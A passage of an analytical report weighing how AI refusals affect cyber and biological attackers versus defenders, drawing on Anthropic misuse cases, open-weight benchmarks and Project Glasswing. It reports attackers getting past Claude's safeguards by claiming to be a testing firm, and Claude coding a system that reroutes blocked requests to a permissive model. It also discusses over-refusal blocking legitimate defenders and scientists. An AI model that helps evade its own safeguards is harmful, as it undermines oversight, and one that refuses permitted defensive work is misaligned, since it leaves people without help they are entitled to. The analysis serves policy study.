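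Criminals can also replace a banned account with a stolen one. The affiliates stole API keys, the credentials that let software use a customer's account, and used one victim's key to run attacks for roughly three weeks. The activity appears under the victim's name, so a company that suspends the account may cut off a legitimate customer. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware crew, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

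But some criminals evidently find the substitutes inadequate. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. The group may have wanted to resell the access rather than use it, but either way it expected the restricted model to be worth more than the ones it already had.

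State groups can replace more of the help they lose to refusals than other attackers can, because they can hire experts and pay for their own computers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. If Claude had refused, the operators could have assigned programmers to the job, as such groups did before, though defenders would have had more time between versions. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for electronic warfare already had a second model running on an internal network. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets had built an offline simulation toolkit that would keep working without Claude. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

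The three classes are becoming harder to tell apart. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage team that targeted roughly fifty organizations were undergraduates, and Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. If models let novices do the kind of damage that once took a skilled team, the attackers whom refusals hinder most also account for more of the harm, even though critics can reasonably say that refusals do little to hinder the most capable attackers.

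Only one of Anthropic's misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone was copying a model's abilities. Anthropic cites the safeguards on these models as a reason. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable was available for less than three months of the period the cases cover, and attackers who could get what they needed from Opus had no reason to try a more restricted model.

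### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who can run an open-weight model doesn't have to worry about filters or suspended accounts, but the model is weaker. Several organizations have tried to measure how much weaker.

The table shows how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, measured as the time since closed models reached a similar level. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, includes estimates of the lag in general ability and in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

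| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organizations used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened.

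AISI's range is wide partly because the lag depends on the task. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

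A few months can make a large difference when closed models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether models could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI turned off the closed models' filters for this test. Members of the public who encounter those filters would get less from the closed models, and may find GLM-5.2 more useful.

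CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. According to the post, though, the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside services that can degrade their performance.

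The lag between the newest models and open-weight ones roughly indicates how long a refusal can delay an attacker who can run an open-weight model. If a service refuses help that only the newest models can give, the attacker has to wait perhaps four to seven months for an open model that can give it. If a year-old model could already help, the attacker doesn't have to wait at all. Refusals therefore hinder such attackers most on the newest models and on tasks that have only just become possible.

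Open models can already do many damaging tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Open models are also cheap enough for attackers to use. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

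Open-weight models refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cybersecurity requests that CAISI sent it, but none of ten exploit-development tasks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. These refusals deter only casual users, since anyone who has the model's parameters can remove its refusal training.

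Some of the substitutes may have been trained on output from the models that refuse. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's own models. It says a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and its account is not an independent finding.

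AISI warns that its cybersecurity results don't carry over to other fields. In biology, CAISI measured how willingly GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It is therefore much less clear how far open models trail closed ones at dangerous biological work.

### The attackers who posed as defenders

GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Linder and colleagues cite, shows why developers hesitate to trust users who say they have permission. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

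Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

The story that the attackers told is the same one that a real penetration tester would tell. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students more often when they mentioned having permission, which seems perverse until one considers who else says such things. (The models in that study date from 2024, so GTG-1002 can't have caused the effect.)

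Distrust of users who claim authorization can be reasonable and still fall mainly on honest people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious, and that 50% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones include a claim of authorization. That gives 500 malicious and 99,900 legitimate requests with the claim. A request with the claim is about five times as likely to be malicious as the average request, so a filter has some reason to treat the claim as a warning sign, even though 99.5% of the requests that include it are legitimate.

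Claude's refusal training didn't prevent the GTG-1002 campaign, because the attackers got past it by posing as a testing firm. Anthropic discovered them by investigating suspicious activity. A reviewer who looks at a whole account can see patterns that no single request reveals, such as a supposed testing firm attacking 30 unrelated organizations at once. The campaign is therefore good evidence for monitoring, but it doesn't show that refusals stop a skilled group with a plausible story.

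### Research with possible weapons uses

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says it isn't claiming that any of them intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. It concerned the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

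Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where it doesn't offer its service. The developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they routed sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for an improved rerouting system, which the developers had described to it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

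In the second case, the refusals deprived the user of more help. A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. By Anthropic's own estimate, they provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, which fits their limited ability in biology.

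The classifiers didn't block the other three projects. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons.

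Press coverage was cautious about what the cases prove. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, refers to "several potential plots" but reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Tom's Guide adds that aggressive safeguards could block legitimate scientists.

This caution is justified. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its reading of the projects, because it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the technical details. It banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, which breaches its terms but isn't evidence of weapons work. Scientists in those regions have to hide their location to use Claude, so secrecy is a weaker sign of bad intent there than elsewhere. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers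 adversarial, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases are evidence about refusals regardless of what the researchers intended. They show that blocked users with money and technical help quickly found another model, that blocking strong models can leave users with much weaker help, and that a classifier built to stop novices may not detect what experts are doing.

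### What is known about uplift in biology

A refusal can hinder an attacker only as much as the model would have helped. Researchers call this extra help uplift, and the best public evidence about it in biology comes from a trial with novices.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted practical tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges decide who succeeded. Earlier studies of this kind were short or had ten or fewer participants.

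In the group with AI models, 5.2% of participants (about 4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others (about 5 of 76). A difference of about one person means very little. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22% or more.

The researchers also estimated that participants with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

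A modest effect on single tasks could matter in a longer project. If a project requires three tasks, and a model makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole project becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Using the ends of the interval instead of 1.4, it becomes 0.4 or 18 times as likely. This assumes that the tasks are independent and hard enough that the chances stay well below 100%. The trial found no such improvement in the full sequence, but nine successes were too few to rule one out.

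Critics of refusals can fairly cite the trial as a sign that a model's good scores on biology questions don't necessarily mean it can make people capable in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to models of roughly that generation, yet hardly any participants finished the sequence. But the trial doesn't show that later models are harmless, because they are considerably stronger and may also explain things better to beginners.

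Because its participants were novices, the trial also can't show how much a strong model would help the people who now worry developers most. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift" concerns capable actors, who already know how to work in a laboratory and may need help with only one difficult step. In support, Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

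Developers have less public evidence for their claims than Hong and colleagues have for theirs. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called the decision precautionary. It now says that Opus 4 was well below the level at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In August 2026, it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5, a newer model, could provide significant uplift. In September, it wrote more cautiously that it could no longer assure people that current models fall below the danger level.

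Refusals also cover only some of the ways a model could help an attacker. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that one of them, who had no background in biology, met no refusals when using a coding agent for sensitive biological modeling. They consider the present risk low and recommend physical checks such as screening DNA orders.

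### Stopping, delaying and exposing attackers

A refusal can stop an attacker, delay the attack or expose the person behind it. The evidence is weakest for stopping attackers. No refusal alone ended an operation in the cases above. Filters can also fail. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found two of its models were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some settings.

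But even if refusals stopped novices every day, investigators would rarely see it, because someone who asks for help with an attack, gets a refusal and gives up leaves almost nothing to investigate. This plausibly happens often, since novices have few good alternatives, but nobody has measured it. An experiment like the one outlined for biologists could measure it by having novices attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task.

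There is better evidence that refusals delay attackers, at least in cybersecurity. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI all found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so an attacker who has to switch to an open-weight model loses some capability for a while. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from testing models and not from watching attackers switch. The delay is also much shorter when another company's strong model will answer, as the users of the chikungunya platform discovered. In biology, the bird flu researcher was limited to weak models, which is a documented loss of help, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how much it slowed the research.

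The best-documented effect is that attackers are exposed. The blocked grant application led Anthropic to an entire platform that it might otherwise have missed, and account monitoring caught GTG-1002 after the model had been helping for some time. These are real detections, although Anthropic reports them itself and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but this total is much less informative because it includes every kind of policy violation.

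Attackers can also be exposed late. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys, long enough to do considerable damage. And a company can only detect people who are still using its service. If refusals drive an attacker to a model on a private computer, the attacker has a weaker tool, but no provider is monitoring its use.

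## Refusals and the balance between attack and defense

If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, refusals by closed models can keep some attackers from using a new ability for about that long. The delay protects people only if defenders use it to prepare, and they may not be able to if closed models refuse them too.

Whether defenders can get ahead depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how much easier or cheaper a technology makes attacking relative to defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it means how much each side has to invest to win. Cybersecurity writers also use it to mean how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful.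 Asking what would move the balance toward defense is more useful.

### One request, one organization and everyone

The more an answer would have helped the person who asked, the more a refusal matters. If an analyst asks how to remove a piece of malware, refusing her helps only the intruder.

For a whole organization, the balance depends on whether its staff can fix weak points before an intruder uses them. Companies benefit from the security work of suppliers such as Apple and Google, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that many also run custom software they have to protect themselves. A hospital gains little from Google's access to a strong model if the flaw is in the hospital's own booking system. One organization's successful defense can also shift attacks to others, since a ransomware group that fails at one hospital may try the next.

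One overlooked flaw in a program can expose all its users, and fixing it can protect them all. Refusing to help someone who maintains a widely used open-source program can therefore do more harm than refusing a hundred analysts. Similarly, a new pathogen threatens everyone without immunity, while a vaccine protects the people who get it and often some of those around them.

A measure that helps one organization can harm others. When a company publishes a security update, customers who install it promptly are safer, but attackers can study the update to learn how to break into the systems of customers who haven't.

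### What happens when both sides invest more

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. For software flaws, they found that extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. But according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), their results varied a great deal between military scenarios, and some weapons, such as missiles, probably favor offense.

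A simplified model shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found and defenders haven't fixed. If defenders fix everything they find, 100 × x(1 − x) flaws remain usable. If they fix only a share g of what they find, 100 × x(1 − gx) remain usable.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
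|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, defenders have fixed most of what attackers discover, and further improvement helps defenders. But if defenders can fix only half of what they find, every improvement in searching leaves attackers with more usable flaws.

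Refusals that hold attackers and defenders back equally can therefore help or hurt. If defenders fix the flaws they find, a new model that would raise the share each side finds from 10% to 30% would increase the flaws attackers can use from 9 in 100 to 21, so refusing everyone would help. A model that would raise both shares from 70% to 90% would reduce usable flaws from 21 to 9, so refusing everyone would hurt.

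Unequal access matters more. Suppose again that defenders fix every flaw they find. If attackers find 90% of the flaws with an open-weight model while refusals keep defenders at 50%, attackers can use 45% of the flaws. If the rates are reversed, attackers can use only 5%.

### How much a head start is worth

Defenders also need time. Suppose attackers get a comparable model 120 days after a new model is released, and a defender needs 60 days with the new model to find and fix the flaws in her software. If she has access on day 0, she finishes on day 60, which is 60 days before attackers get their model. If the service blocks her for the first 90 days, she finishes on day 150, and her software is exposed for 30 days.

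Let b be the number of days a defender is blocked, w the days she needs for the work, and L the days before attackers get a comparable model. She is exposed for b + w − L days, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table gives more invented cases.

| Case | Defender finishes | Attackers get the ability | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender has early access | Day 60 | Day 120 | 0 |
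| Defender blocked for 90 days | Day 150 | Day 120 | 30 |
| Service refuses nobody | Day 60 | Day 0 | 60 |
| Defender blocked for 90 days, but attackers already have a substitute | Day 150 | Day 0 | 150 |
| Defender has early access but needs 200 days | Day 200 | Day 120 | 80 |

Refusing everyone for 90 days leaves this defender better off than refusing nobody, because attackers have to wait longer than she does. She is worse off only if the block lasts longer than the attackers' wait, or if they never had to wait. Critics of refusals believe many attackers already don't have to wait.

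The example leaves out the time other people take to install the defender's fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others. If installation adds 87 days, even the defender with access on day 0 doesn't have her customers patched until day 147, so they are exposed for 27 days.

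Some organizations are much slower to fix flaws. The security company Detectify found that its public-sector customers resolved only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days of detecting them, compared with 46.2% for consumer goods companies, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). The causes include old equipment, slow procurement and systems that are hard to take offline, and a model that is better at finding flaws would not remove any of them.

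A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update to infer what was wrong. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models do this with their safeguards turned off. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches in roughly 12 hours. It also built eight that took full control of a Windows machine, at about $2,000 each. This kind of work used to take experts weeks, and updates often take more than a few hours to reach users.

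These tests covered only one step of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. But attackers do move quickly. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). That average leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 87 days.

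Defenders may gain more from responding faster than from finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then acts. When attacks were very cheap, the defender's best plan put all the extra investment into response and none into discovery. The defender's total cost was 4.10 under this plan, compared with 6.57 under a plan that could improve only discovery, and the expected time under compromise was 0.30 instead of 0.79, all in the model's own units. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that blocking incident responders could do more harm than blocking people who search for new flaws.

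### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the main real-world test of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them on its own. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first participants in a similar effort the same month, with $10 million in credits for defenders.

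In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the first partners would have a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months, and the new ones about two months less. (By late 2026 a successor, Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted organizations.)

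The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says they had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't check them until the companies publish the details.

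Some outside evidence suggests that discovery increased. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. But OpenAI's customers were also using AI to search for flaws, so the increase can't all be attributed to Glasswing.

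Anthropic also did its own scanning of open-source software, and those results are easier to follow because the company publishes a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the counts of reports and patches in May in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
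| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported 21. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. That is far longer than the lead Anthropic expected to have.

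This estimate is rough because some patches appear without an announcement, and some reports don't describe real flaws and will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without having an outside firm check them first. Still, fixing flaws was clearly the slow part, and by May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

Companies patched flaws in their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers took more than six months to patch 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, although a much stronger model had found some of those. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

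#### What outsiders could verify

The security company VulnCheck has followed the project most closely. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published that year. He notes that Anthropic's detailed ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard shows 629.

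Nobody has explained this gap publicly. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, because maintainers usually publish a catalogue entry along with a fix, and Garrity found twice as many entries as the ledger has fixes. He also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws. This makes the project look worse than it was for maintainers, because most of these flaws had not yet been reported to them. But it is a fair way to judge how much safer the software has become.

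Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. This rate includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers judged the findings less favorably. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Curl is one well-tested project and may not be typical. But among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

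Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Another security company had found at least one of them, in the encryption software OpenSSL, and supplied the fix. If defenders with other tools can find the same flaws, attackers probably can too, and each month a report spends in the queue shortens defenders' head start.

Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws had been exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the project worked, because attackers have less chance to use a flaw that defenders fix first. The number alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rapid7 likewise reports that attacks have not risen in step with AI-driven discovery, and that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked mentioned AI as part of an operation.

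After the May update, Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, the partners' lead was smaller than Anthropic believed, and withholding the model from everyone else provided less protection.

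Glasswing shows that selected defenders can find and fix many flaws before a model becomes public. How many attacks this prevented is unknown, because there was no comparison group of similar organizations without access. Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence that a program's owner can use a head start well, though the evidence from the open-source backlog that access alone is not enough is equally strong.

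### Why a head start may be worth less in biology

Software defenders can look for the same flaws attackers do and fix them before an attack, but vaccine developers can't remove the weaknesses of the human immune system, and they often can't start on a specific vaccine until they know the pathogen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a very capable protein model that may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

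Countermeasures also take much longer. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading or send out an update that makes people immune overnight. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely tested vaccines about 11 months later. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to give them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine takes 330 days to develop and attackers get a comparable model on day 120. If developers know the threat in advance and start on day 0, they finish 210 days after the attackers get the model. Blocking the developers for 90 days widens that gap to 300 days. If they learn of the pathogen only when it starts to spread, their earlier access gives them no lead, and they finish 330 days after the spread begins unless the model speeds up the work itself.

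Attackers in biology also need time, because they still have to do difficult laboratory work after getting a model's advice. Hardly any of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed even the core tasks. If the work takes a year, developers who know what to prepare for could finish first even after a 90-day block. The time attackers need gives biological defenders an advantage that software defenders are losing, because a model can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

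The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single study suggesting that biology currently favors offense and that AI may tilt the balance further. The report describes how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question and warns that AI developed for defense can speed up offensive work.

### The case for early access in biology

Some biological defenses resemble software patches. After Microsoft's test of DNA screening, a few companies could update their software and make it harder for any customer to order the toxin variants. Nobody had to identify a particular attacker or vaccinate anyone. Defenders with early access to a stronger model could look for the next gap before attackers get the same model.

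Disease surveillance can also benefit from a lead. Laboratories look for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in patients' samples or wastewater, and better software could help them notice an unfamiliar pathogen sooner. If an outbreak doubles in size every week, noticing it three weeks earlier means responding when it is about one-eighth as large. Removing human DNA from patients' samples, the task that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, is part of this work, and help with it would add little to anyone's ability to build a weapon.

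Vaccine developers can also prepare by studying families of viruses before a particular member causes an outbreak, and by improving design and manufacturing methods that would work against many diseases. This work is useful even if there is never an attack, because natural outbreaks will still happen. The researcher in Nigeria who wanted a Lassa fever vaccine was responding to a disease that already kills people.

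A 90-day delay in access might hardly affect a vaccine that needs years of trials, but it could leave a known gap in DNA screening open for three more months. The case for early access is strongest for work that protects against many threats and reveals little about how to create one.

### When refusals favor each side

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) offers another way to compare what attackers and defenders lose when a service refuses to help. It defines an "arms race ratio", R, as the increase in insecurity from an extra unit of AI for attackers divided by the decrease from an extra unit for defenders. When R is above 1, an extra unit helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

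For small changes, it follows that a refusal improves security only if

R × (help attackers lose) > help defenders lose.

If R is 2, refusals improve security as long as attackers lose more than half as much help as defenders. If R is 0.5, attackers have to lose more than twice as much. As before, only help that a side can't replace counts. Nobody has measured R for real services, and it can change as the two sides invest. In the model, attackers can use AI to strengthen their attacks and, once defenders have invested in AI themselves, to weaken the defenders' AI.

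The evidence suggests some conditions under which each side benefits from refusals.

| Condition | Refusals tend to favor attackers when | Refusals tend to favor defenders when |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Attackers have an equally good tool and defenders don't | Attackers have to wait months for one |
| Access | The service blocks defenders along with attackers | Defenders get access first |
| Capacity to fix | Defenders could fix what they find and protect many users | Flaws would pile up without fixes |
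| Timing | An intruder is already inside | Defenders can use the delay to prepare |
| Countermeasures | A fix is quick and reaches everyone | A countermeasure takes years or doesn't exist |

Several of these conditions can apply at once and support different conclusions. An overworked open-source project may gain almost nothing from another thousand reports but would benefit from help writing patches. Refusing to help its maintainers write them would favor attackers, particularly if the flaws are already public. Refusing an anonymous user who wants working exploits for those flaws would favor defenders, as long as the user has no good substitute.

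In biology, instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could do enormous harm before anyone has a countermeasure, and most defenders don't need them. Refusing such requests favors defenders even if it mainly delays the attacker. But if an AI service also refuses people who repair DNA screening or analyze patients' samples, it slows some of the few defenses that can work before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

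## Deciding by content, harm and context instead of by subject

People who repair DNA screening and people who want to evade it ask about the same subject, so a service that decides by subject can't help the first group and refuse the second. Researchers and companies have proposed deciding instead by what an answer would contain, how much harm it could do, and which system the user is working on.

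### Three training targets

An analyst might give a model a malware sample and ask what it does. Another user might ask for a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has already announced and patched. A developer could train a model to refuse listed subjects, to follow instructions from authorized people, or to weigh the likely harm of an answer against its benefit.

| Training target | Analyzing a malware sample | Writing a working exploit | What it gets wrong |
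|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse listed subjects | Refuses, because malware is on the list | Refuses everyone | Blocks defenders and misses dangers that aren't on the list |
| Follow authorized instructions | Helps if the user has permission | Helps if the target's owner has agreed | Accepts false claims and blocks harmless users who have nothing to show |
| Weigh harm against benefit | Helps almost anyone | Depends on how many systems are unpatched and what is already public | Misjudges some cases and is hard to predict |

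A list of subjects can miss a dangerous request that sounds routine. Linder and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to change when a hospital's backup power switches on. The request sounds like maintenance, but they put it in their highest risk category because the change could kill patients.

A rule of following authorized instructions suits penetration testing. But the model usually gets only a claim of permission, and the operators of GTG-1002 also claimed to have permission. Real authorization doesn't make a project safe, since a military institute can authorize dangerous research. And someone who finds malware on her own laptop may have no document proving she is allowed to examine it.

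A model that weighs harm would easily reach the right decision on the malware sample, which is to explain it, because the malware already exists and an explanation mostly helps people remove it. The exploit is harder to judge. Organizations often take months to install a patch, so an exploit for a known flaw can still do a lot of damage, and the model rarely has information about how many systems remain exposed.

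### Scoring a request on five dimensions

Linder and colleagues, most of them from the security company Irregular, published a method for this kind of weighing in February 2026. They ignore the user's stated purpose and rate the technical content of a request on five dimensions. They don't rate the two requests above, so the scores in the table are estimates based on the paper's category descriptions.

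| Dimension | What it measures | Malware sample | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Moderate |
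| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

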